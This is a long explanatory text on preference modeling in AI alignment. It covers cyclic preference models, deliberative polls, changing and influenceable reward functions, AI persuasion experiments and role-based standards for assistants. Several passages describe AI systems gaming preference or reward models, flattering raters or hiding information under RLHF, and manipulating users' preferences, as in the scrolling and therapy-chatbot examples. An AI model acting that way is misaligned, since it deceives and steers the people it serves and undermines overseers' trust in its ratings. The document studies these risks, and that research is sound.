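W is a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping the two responses changes the sign of the result but not its size. If the response vectors are two-dimensional and equal in length, each response is a point on a circle and beats any response less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart and the log-odds are 0.8 times the sine of the angle between them, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of about 0.69, or ln 2. This is the cycle that no single score could fit.

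No point on the circle can represent a response that beats all three, because A, B and C can't all be less than half a turn ahead of the same point. Adding dimensions solves this case. But Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle can't be represented together with a response that beats everything in it. This is a serious limitation, since a chatbot may have one excellent answer and several flawed ones that people rank in a cycle.

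Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

s(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

The excellent answer gets a high r, and the second part represents the cycle among the other answers. This method relies on a theorem that any such preferences split in exactly one way into a ranking and a cyclic part, if the cyclic part must average zero for each answer.

The ranking part may not match the order people would choose by majority vote. For the three recipes, the exact split gives chili a score of 0.27 and pasta 0.60, and the cyclic part adds 0.73 in chili's favor when the two are compared. The combined model correctly predicts that chili wins, but reading the ranking part alone as the raters' shared values would put pasta first. The trained model also didn't separate the two parts cleanly. In one model that Huang and colleagues checked, the vectors' average was far from zero, so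 the part meant to be cyclic may have captured some of the ranking.

They tested the method on RewardBench 2, where a model mostly has to pick the best of four responses. They trained each type of model from two language models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Skew-symmetric (better of two sizes) | 56.40% | 70.08% |
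| Ranking plus cyclic part (better of two sizes) | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The gains over Bradley–Terry are 1.7 and 0.85 percentage points. Small design choices sometimes mattered almost as much. Removing a limit on vector length raised one Llama version's score by 0.58 points. The benchmark is also a weak test of cycles, since most of its questions have a best answer. A more direct test used artificial data in which one response beat three others that formed a cycle. On that data, the combined model learned faster than the skew-symmetric one and ended up more accurate.

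Huang and colleagues also used the models to train chatbots. Their training method emphasizes the ranking early on and gradually brings in the cyclic part. With Gemma-2B as the preference model, the resulting chatbot scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 42.1% for the skew-symmetric model and 40.9% for Bradley–Terry, both with an older training method. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from representing cycles. In the third round, the last reported for this comparison, the method's formula still gives the ranking a weight of 1.58 and the cyclic part only 0.42.

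### When the comparisons are biased

All these methods try to represent the raters' choices more accurately. Munos and colleagues write that, with unlimited data, the ideal preference model would output the probability that a random person prefers one response to the other. That model would also reproduce any bias that affects this probability.

Suppose raters compare a short, correct answer with a padded one, and 70% choose the padded one because its length makes it look thorough. Two responses can't form a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry model fits the votes perfectly, as does a preference model. Without a penalty for drifting, reward maximization and the Nash policy both give the padded answer every time, even if all the raters would choose the short one after checking the facts. Huang and colleagues note that training with the skew-symmetric model tends to produce longer responses, which is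 why one of their benchmarks adjusts for length. They don't establish whether raters' biases are the cause.

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimizing preferences directly could help avoid reward hacking. This removes the errors that come from forcing cyclic preferences into a single score. But a preference model is also a learned approximation, and searching for a policy that beats every other can exploit its mistakes, just as searching for a high reward can exploit a reward model's.

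Siththaranjan and colleagues' framework treats both a rater's irrationality and differences between raters as hidden context. This simplifies the mathematics, since either can make the same pair of responses produce different votes. But a developer should usually respect a difference in taste and correct a misreading, and the developer can't tell from a wide range of predicted scores which of the two caused it.

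Faithfully modeling a cycle of preferences can preserve a mistake. Suppose someone chooses among Tversky's five gambles by ignoring small differences in the odds. Each gamble beats two of the others and loses to two, so the Nash policy picks each a fifth of the time, including the one with the lowest average payout. A reward model fitted to the same choices would score all five equally. If the person would prefer the best odds after noticing the differences, neither method could detect that from their choices.

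## Preferences that change through deliberation and influence

People's preferences can change, as when someone leaves a debate supporting a policy they used to oppose, or has a child and cares less about their career. This differs from correcting a mistake. A gambler who notices better odds and switches to them still wants the same thing as before. When preferences do change, a utility function fitted beforehand will mispredict later choices. It is also unclear which preferences an AI system should serve, especially if the system caused the change.

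### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, researchers brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend of political discussion. The event, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, which measures what a random sample of the public thinks before and after a chance to study the issues. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, discussed them in groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires before the event and again at the end. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending.

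*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. Some of the shifts in opinion after deliberation were very large.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
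| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The control group's views hardly changed. Among participants, the two parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the change in participants' views had disappeared ten months later. Their ratings were combined into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seems to have disappeared.

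A year after the event, however, participants intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged, since participants followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their own opinions. Some of the gap probably existed beforehand, because the control group started out slightly more conservative and less educated. But a statistical model that allowed for such differences still underestimated Biden's support among participants with middling views.

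Fishkin and colleagues argue that the return to old opinions doesn't matter for public consultation, which aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a government deciding on a bill, but less convincing for an assistant that will serve someone for years, because the person may have held the "considered" preferences for only a weekend. People may have drifted back because they forgot what they had learned or because they thought it over and found their old view better, and the ratings would look the same in either case.

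### An AI mediator

Deliberation can also shift opinions when participants never speak to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system of language models to mediate between small groups in the UK, usually of five people. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and returned the winner of this simulated election. After people criticized the winning statement, the system repeated the process.

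Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of an issue minus the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one of the three main samples, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

To test whether seeing other people's opinions was enough to explain the change, the researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without a mediator. Agreement in those groups didn't change. In a separate comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. But opinions also seemed to converge when the human's statement won, so mediation itself may matter more than who does it. Participants gave their positions immediately before and after a session of about an hour, so the 8-point rise could have faded later,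 as the shifts in Dallas did.

People's positions after deliberation depended partly on who else was in their group. The more someone endorsed the final statement, the more their new position reflected the others' initial views. Majorities also grew more often than minorities did. The same person might therefore have reached a different conclusion in a different group.

### When reflection has more than one endpoint

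Defenders of utility models can reply that most of these people changed their beliefs and kept their values. A Democrat who stops supporting a $15 minimum wage after hearing how it would affect poorer regions may care about low-paid workers as much as before. The same utility function over outcomes, combined with different beliefs about what the policy would do, can then explain both opinions.

If people changed their opinions only by updating their beliefs correctly, the order in which they heard the evidence would make no difference, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the same final answer in any order. Real opinions can depend on the order. Suppose a voter's support starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each argument in favor moves it halfway to 10 while each argument against moves it halfway to 0. If the voter hears one argument in favor and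 then one against, support rises to 7.5 and then falls to 3.75. In the reverse order, it falls to 2.5 and then rises to 6.25. The same two arguments leave the voter opposed in the first case and supportive in the second.

Neither deliberation experiment compared two orders of the same arguments, so they can't show how common order effects are. There is evidence of related effects, though. The order of survey questions can change people's answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also cites studies in which people come to value an option more because they chose it, mostly when their initial preference was weak.

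Order-dependence is a problem for the view that an adviser should serve a person's informed preferences. If what a person would want after hearing all the arguments depends on which argument comes last, there is no single set of informed preferences for the adviser to serve. The view is attractive because it lets an adviser correct mistakes without imposing the adviser's own values. For example, if a patient refuses a drug because of a false belief about its side effects, a doctor who explains the facts is helping the patient get what they already want.

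Someone who holds this view could keep only the rankings that every reasonable course of reflection supports. Much like Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, this would settle the easy cases and leave the others open. Someone would still have to decide which courses of reflection are reasonable.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further difficulty with "transformative experiences", such as having a child. No amount of information beforehand can fully tell people what parenthood will be like for them, and becoming parents may change what they care about. Someone who now values freedom and travel might, as a parent, be glad to have given them up, but might have been equally glad to remain childless.

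Richard Pettigrew argues that people should give some weight to their past, present and future values. This avoids giving one moment complete authority, but someone has to choose the weights, and a person's earlier and later utilities share no common scale, just as two different people's utilities don't. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses this idea to argue against AI systems that hold people to their current values.

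### When an AI system changes what people want

Suppose a user values a quiet evening at 1 and an evening of scrolling at 0. An assistant could persuade the user to scroll, after which the user would value scrolling at 3 and still value a quiet evening at 1. Persuasion lowers the evening's value from 1 to 0 by the user's earlier preferences, but raises it from 1 to 3 by the later ones.

Averaging the two sets of values doesn't protect the user. If the later values get a weight of *w*, persuasion is worthwhile when 3*w* is more than 1, which means when *w* is above one-third. If the assistant could make the user crave scrolling ten times as much, that threshold would fall to one-thirtieth. A strong enough craving will outweigh the user's original wishes at any positive weight the designer picks.

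Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of problems in which a person's values can change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed while the system's actions change the world. In their model, actions can also change the person's state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function. Each reward function can score any event, including one that happens while the person holds different values.

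They compared eight objectives for an AI system. To apply them to the example, suppose persuasion on the first evening changes the user's values from the second evening onward, and the user scrolls on all ten evenings. Without the assistant, the user would keep the original values and have ten quiet evenings.

| Objective | Values that score each evening | Would it persuade? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
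| Real-time reward | The user's values that evening | Yes, 27 against 10 | Favors making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's values at the end | Yes, 30 against 10 | Ignores what the user wanted before |
| Initial reward | The user's values at the start | No | Resists later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the user would have had without the system | No | Gives no credit for better values that the system helps the user develop |
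| Constrained real-time reward | The user's values that evening, but the system must leave their development unchanged | No | Forbids helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | The user's current values, ignoring later evenings | No | Can't see the long-term harm of tempting content |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
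| ParetoUD | Every set of values the user could come to hold, each with a veto | No | Often allows only inaction |

Maximizing real-time reward, which measures how satisfied people are at each moment, can favor changing their preferences. Persuading the user earns 0 on the first evening and 3 on the second, while leaving the user alone earns 1 each evening, so this objective favors persuasion over two evenings but not over one. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that influence always yields more total reward over a long enough period if the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to maximizing real-time reward.

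A system that looks only one step ahead would avoid this kind of persuasion, but it would have an incentive to show clickbait, because it would count the immediate click and ignore the later loss of the user's trust. It would also be less useful because it couldn't plan ahead.

Final reward is even more permissive, because it uses the user's final preferences to score everything that happened earlier too. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual form of RLHF, in which raters judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by flattering raters or hiding information from them, as long as they are satisfied at the end.

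Scoring everything by the user's initial values protects the user in this example only because the assistant arrived before the user took up scrolling. If it had arrived afterward, it would encourage scrolling every evening. If the user later began to prefer quiet evenings, the assistant would have a reason to reverse that change.

Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from their initial values. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. His initial values still imply that the assistant should push him into it and keep him there. Optimizing natural shifts reward can have the same result if he would have kept the ambition without the assistant. So can optimizing privileged reward, if the designer picks the ambition as the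 correct value.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could hold. Among the policies that pass this test, it must choose one for which no alternative is better by some set of values and worse by none. Suppose the assistant could silence notifications, which would make a quiet evening better by the user's present values. If silencing them would be worse than doing nothing by the scrolling values, the assistant must not do it, even if the user never comes to hold those values.

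### Why the numbers cannot settle it

Carroll and colleagues' strongest argument compares two stories that are mathematically identical, with the same rewards and the same effects for each action. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she would welcome the nudges once she felt energized. Yet most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana.

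Likewise, if we replace the quiet evening in the scrolling example with an evening on the sofa, and scrolling with a dance class, every number stays the same but persuasion looks much more acceptable. A formula that uses only these numbers gives the same result in both cases, so we can't use it to recommend persuasion in one and forbid it in the other.

One reply, which seems right, is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as whether the system lied or whether the person had asked for help. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has chosen an objective for a problem with changing rewards, a single fixed reward function can represent it by scoring whole histories of events and states of mind. So a utility function can represent the judgment that Diana's change was good and Bob's was bad. But someone has to make that judgment first, and in practice it is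 hard to record everything that bears on it.

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. In their view, AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit how the systems influence them. They propose that a system maximize its best estimate of the person's well-being within limits. For example, the system should not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, and the person should be able to endorse the outcome afterward.

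These two limits don't rule out the scrolling. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's final preferences, so a user who has come to love scrolling will endorse it, just as under final reward. The system could also reduce inner conflict by weakening the user's wish for quiet evenings. Kanwal and Tran also want to keep people's beliefs well grounded and to limit manipulation directly, and preventing the scrolling would depend mostly on those requirements.

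### How persuasive AI systems are

Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can change people's opinions enough to make shifting preferences a practical problem for utility models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. In the first study, AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The corresponding figure for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance, was 8.3 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

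The effects extend to behavior. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained after a month. A month is long enough for the remaining change to affect a vote, a purchase or the next round of ratings used to train a chatbot.

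These experiments measured opinions on particular policies, and such opinions can change while deeper values stay the same. The researchers also instructed the systems to persuade, so the results show what such systems can do, not what ordinary assistants do by default. Carroll and colleagues worry that training could produce persuasion without any such instruction, simply because persuasion raises the score.

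### Learning, manipulation and who decides

Hackenburg and colleagues' results make it hard to distinguish learning from manipulation by whether a person was influenced through information or tricks. The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. A long stream of factual claims can teach people a great deal, but it can also mislead them if every claim supports the same side.

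How the change came about is a better guide to whether it was learning or manipulation. Participants in Dallas heard both sides, could send questions to neutral fact-checkers and gave their final opinions in private. More than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Those conditions make it easier to call a change of mind learning, even if it later faded. A user whose assistant waited until they were tired, or hid its goal, would have good reason to call the same change manipulation.

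It is also useful to ask whether the person accepts how they were influenced, but the answer depends on when they are asked. Bob may not mind once he believes the conspiracy theories. Asking beforehand solves that problem and would let Diana request the nudges she knows she will resist later. But people can be wrong beforehand too. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's initial preferences and then encourages the unhealthy thinking the user endorsed at the time. Agreement in advance should therefore count for a lot, but people also need a way to change their minds without the system steering them.

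Developers make many of these decisions when they choose what a system will maximize, whether or not they see this as a decision about values. Even a mediator meant to be neutral depends on such choices. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that a different rule for combining the predicted rankings could give minority views more weight. In Dallas, an advisory committee whose members held opposing political views checked the briefing materials for balance, and the members had to judge for themselves what balance meant. Someone has to make similar judgments about an assistant that can change what its users want, and a developer that earns more when people scroll has a conflict of interest in making those judgments.

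## What could supplement or replace inferred utility

Developers who fit a utility function to people's choices must make an assumption about how people make mistakes, and they can't check that assumption from the choices alone. Researchers have proposed modeling the effort of thinking, recording how long people take to choose, and asking people which choices they regret. Others want AI systems to follow agreed standards of behavior instead of trying to satisfy preferences.

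### Charging for thought

Comparing dishes takes effort, so a diner who always takes the first one in the line may not be biased. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call behavior resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort. They keep the utility function but subtract a penalty for thinking. In their account of anchoring, people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate step by step until another step isn't worth the time and effort, which leaves the estimate too close to the anchor. In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found that people adjusted further when the penalty for errors was high and less when the penalty for taking time was high.

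Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, sets out a standard model of this kind, known as rational inattention. The person maximizes

average payoff − κ × information

Here the information is a measure of how closely the person's choices track the facts, and κ is the price of each unit. If the person starts with no reason to favor either of two options, and the better one is worth *d* more, the chance of picking it is

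P(better option) = 1 / [1 + exp(−d/κ)]

This is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1/κ, but here the choices are noisy because being more accurate would take too much effort.

The model can also explain a bias towards the front dish. Suppose one dish is worth £1 more to the diner than the other, and the better dish is at the front on four days out of five. If κ is £1, the diner does best by never looking. Always taking the front dish loses an average of 20p a day, and any amount of looking would cost more than it saved. If κ is 33p, the diner should look a little, and will then take the front dish on 83% of days and get the better dish on 95%.

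This would be useful to an assistant that orders lunch. Comparing dishes takes effort for the diner but little for the assistant, so the assistant should order the better dish every day instead of copying the diner's habit.

To do so, the assistant needs to know the diner's costs. A diner who never looks would behave the same way at any κ above about 72p, or if the better dish were worth £10 more than the other and κ were £10. A modeler who sets the cost after seeing the behavior can explain almost any choice by saying that more thought wasn't worth it. The model makes testable predictions only if the modeler assumes the cost stays fixed when something else changes. For example, if the better dish became worth £2 more than the other and κ stayed at £1, the diner should start looking and take the front dish on only 89% of days.

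The anchoring experiments pass a test of this kind. Other biases, such as preference reversals, do less well, since they persist when people play for real money. A defender could reply that the stakes were too low to justify more thought, but that reply again depends on an unmeasured amount of mental effort.

People can also work out only so much with a reasonable amount of time and effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical computation produces choices that satisfy the axioms. People with such utility functions have to approximate, and two people with the same values may use different shortcuts.

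### What response times add

Someone who picks the same option every time may have a mild preference or a strong one. How quickly they choose can help show which. Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for A or B. The running total starts at 0 and drifts toward A at an average rate *v*, the utility of A minus that of B. The person picks A if the total reaches a threshold *b*, and B if it reaches −*b*.

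Let *z* be 1 if the person picks A and −1 if they pick B, and let *T* be the time taken. When the person decides, the total is *b* times *z*. The drift has contributed *v* times *T*, and the noise has contributed nothing on average, because it is as likely to push the total up as down. Therefore

b·E[z] = v·E[T], so v = b·E[z] / E[T]

where E means the average over many choices. Dividing the average choice by the average response time gives the strength of preference, up to the unknown scale *b*. Suppose someone takes soup over a burger 20 times out of 20, in an average of two seconds, and cake over liver 20 times out of 20, in an average of one second. The ratios are 1/2 and 1, so the preference for cake over liver is about twice as strong. The choices alone would not show this.

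Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proved a related result in 2021 that doesn't depend on the details of the drift-diffusion model. Suppose someone chooses a burger over soup on 73 days out of 100. The usual formula implies that the burger has the higher utility, but only because it assumes a particular shape for the noise. The burger might be better by 1 on those 73 days and the soup better by 4 on the other 27, which would put soup ahead by 0.35 on average. If people decide faster when the utility gap is larger, the soup choices will be the quicker ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed that if burger choices outnumber soup choices within every time limit, however short, the burger has the higher average utility whatever the shape of the noise.

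Response times can also reveal how strongly different raters feel, which can't be seen from pooled votes alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the average strength of preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. Suppose half of the raters have a drift (strength of preference) of 3 toward response B, the other half have a drift of 1 toward response A, and everyone's threshold is 1. The average drift is 1 toward B, but B gets only 56% of the votes, from which the Bradley–Terry model infers a drift of about 0.12. Dividing the pooled average choice by the pooled average time gives 0.21, which is still far too low, because this ratio works only when all raters have the same drift.

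Echenique and colleagues instead weight each vote by its response time. A very quick vote made after *t* seconds gets a weight of roughly *b*/*t* − 1/*b*, where *b* is the threshold, so raters with strong preferences count for more. They prove that the weighted average is correct for any mix of drifts. They estimate *b* from the fastest responses, whose frequency depends mainly on it.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They wanted to estimate how much people care on average about the amount compared with the delay. Measured as an angle, the estimate from choices alone was about 6.5 degrees from the target, and the estimate that also used response times was less than 4 degrees away. The improvement is small because the standard method was already close. The target came from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each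 person separately, so the test shows that the method works when data from different people are pooled, but not that it measures what people value.

The method assumes that all raters share one threshold. Suppose two raters each pick A 73% of the time, but the first takes 0.92 seconds on average and the second takes 3.7 seconds. The second rater has half the drift and twice the threshold, so the first rater's preference is twice as strong, but the simple ratio would make it four times as strong. A researcher could estimate each rater's drift and threshold from many choices, but not from one.

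Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used response times to predict the choices of unfamiliar people. They trained the language model GPT-2 to infer a person's preferences from a few example choices. They did this first with simulated people, then with data from 42 real people who chose between gambles on which of two foods they would get. The food results in the table are for 16 example choices.

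| Data given to GPT-2 | Accuracy for people like those in training | Accuracy for a different group |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated choices | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulated choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food choices and response times | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most with unfamiliar people. Sun and colleagues also say that adapting to these people from choices alone is impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified network that applies one fixed linear rule to a summary of the choices. In the model they assume, ordinary logistic regression could recover a new person's preferences from enough choices, and response times reduce the number needed.

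A more serious problem is that a strong bias can also produce fast choices. The person who chooses a doughnut 70% of the time does so because temptation adds 1.5 in the doughnut's favor, outweighing a true preference of 0.65 for salad. If temptation speeds up the drift toward the doughnut, the net drift is 0.85. The ratio of choice to time correctly gives 0.85, but this figure combines preference and temptation. Someone who chooses the doughnut quickly may be strongly tempted and enjoy it no more than a salad.

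Response times can expose some other biases. In the basic model, a person takes equally long on average to pick either option. If a diner starts closer to the threshold for the front dish, they will pick that dish faster, on average, than the other one. This pattern is evidence of a head start, but a researcher still has to decide whether the head start is a mistake.

Timing is also harder to use with chatbot responses than with snacks. A rater may spend a minute reading and two seconds deciding, and longer responses take longer to read. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time not spent deciding, but note that standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times.

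### Differences that raters miss

Xing is concerned with raters who never notice what matters. A 50–50 split between two responses may mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people spotted. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and models both with the formula

log-odds = η + β·Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that a careful rater would see. The multiplier β is the attention the comparison gets, and η is any default tendency, such as favoring a familiar format. Unlike the β in the Boltzmann formula, this β can vary between comparisons.

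Uneven attention can put responses in the wrong order even when most raters choose the better response in every pair. Suppose A is the best response, B is second and C is worst, but C's flaw is obvious beside B and easy to miss beside A. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%. More votes would not correct this. Low attention also makes each vote less informative. Xing proves that when the differences in log-odds are small, halving the attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of votes needed to tell which response is better.

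Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Among 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, significantly more than the roughly 2.5% expected from random noise alone (p = .008). But a single score for each chatbot still predicted the votes almost as well as possible. As Xing acknowledges, pooling people with different tastes could also produce the excess, so it is weak evidence of uneven attention.

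The evidence on timing comes from Xing's reanalysis of an earlier experiment with a simpler task, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, and a single response time carried 0.035 bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds, so a developer would need many response times to estimate a difference precisely.

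Xing suggests that response times could help separate close comparisons from hidden differences. The experiment doesn't show this, because the angles were plainly visible. A rater who overlooks a false claim in a fluent answer has no reason to decide faster or slower than if the claim were true. To find hidden differences, a developer would have to change how people rate, for example by giving some raters more time or help checking facts, and see whether their choices change.

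### Asking people about their own mistakes

Behavior can't supply the assumptions needed to separate values from biases, so in a 2019 research agenda Stuart Armstrong proposed getting them from people's own judgments. He starts with comparisons people make in their heads, such as imagining two situations and judging one worse. When these comparisons conflict, people's preferences about their own preferences help determine how much each comparison counts.

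An algorithm needs an explicit rule for inferring what people value from what they say about their choices. One possible rule is that if someone sincerely calls a choice a mistake, the alternative was better for them. Suppose Nora, who picks salad in the morning and cake in the evening, says each morning that the previous night's cake was a mistake. Under this rule, the algorithm can reject the explanations that she values exactly what she eats or that she values nothing and eats from habit, but it can't reject the explanation that she prefers salad and eats cake out of weak will.

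People's judgments about their choices contain information, since the Cornell students who reviewed their answers mostly changed ones that conflicted. But the rule is hard to apply when the judgments conflict. Suppose Nora calls the evening cake a mistake on 80 mornings out of 100, but on only 30 evenings out of 100. If the algorithm weights morning and evening judgments equally, it counts the cake as a mistake 55% of the time and orders salad. If it gives evening judgments more than 60% of the weight, it orders cake. Asking Nora which judgments to trust may not resolve the conflict, since she may trust her morning judgments in the morning and her evening ones in the evening.

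Formal theories of argument can organize such a dispute but may not resolve it. *Beyond Preferences* describes frameworks that take a list of arguments, record which ones count against which, and compute the sets of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together. If Nora's morning and evening judgments count against each other and nothing else is relevant, there are two acceptable sets, each containing one judgment. *Beyond Preferences* suggests that a system may need to keep both sets to avoid dogmatism. Nora's assistant could then explain the conflict to her, but it would still need a rule for what to order if she didn't answer.

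Judgments also shift with circumstances. *Beyond Preferences* draws on work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their preferences to what is available. Someone who has never been able to afford fresh food may not regard their diet as a mistake, and the rule would then treat that diet as what they value. An assistant can change people's judgments too. If its score falls whenever users express regret, it can raise the score by giving better help or by talking them out of their regret.

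### Standards for an assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, questions whether preferences should be the target at all. It argues that people's preferences come from their values, reasons and social norms, and change with the situation, so an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which isn't the same as maximizing its user's preferences.

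They argue that developers already do this without describing it that way. When a rater says which response follows the instructions better, the rater is judging how good each one is *as* a response to those instructions, and need not want either. For example, a vegetarian can judge which of two roast lamb recipes is clearer. On this view, RLHF uses ratings as evidence of a standard, and a reward model that has learned the standard for one task may be a poor guide to another.

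Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually decide how to trade cost against quality. They see a problem when one system adds up rewards across many tasks. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for booking a flight but only 5 for helping with a tax return. It would gain by steering its user toward flights, even if the user came for help with their taxes. One possible solution is a system that ranks outcomes within each task but has no preference between outcomes that belong to different tasks, so it gains nothing by steering the user from one task to another. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

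Their ideal assistant accepts that it may be wrong about what its user wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the user understand them and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them. It also takes other people into account, and might refuse a request to harm someone. Such an assistant would not need to establish whether Nora's evening cake is a lapse. It could remind her what she said that morning and let her choose.

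Other people matter even more when developers set standards for everyone. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences favors building it, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, a majority vote will train a system to ignore it, so developers might give more weight to the people it harms. The researchers want the standards to rest on mutual agreement among people with different interests. Their argument is mainly philosophical, and they don't test whether assistants trained this way serve people better.

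The approach also helps when people's preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which builds on this argument, points out that ordinary preference training fixes its target when developers collect the data, but users keep changing. A standard such as "don't manipulate people" can stay the same while their wishes change, although people may later revise what they count as manipulation.

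### The Model Spec as a written standard

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, is a practical example of written guidance. OpenAI announced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which explained that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. "Care" includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

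Some of this closely resembles the ideal assistant in *Beyond Preferences*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it on reflection. The model may point this out and help the user think. But OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and tells the model not to treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An assistant that maximized the user's informed preferences would not have this restriction, so it could refuse to send the email if it was confident enough that the user would regret it.

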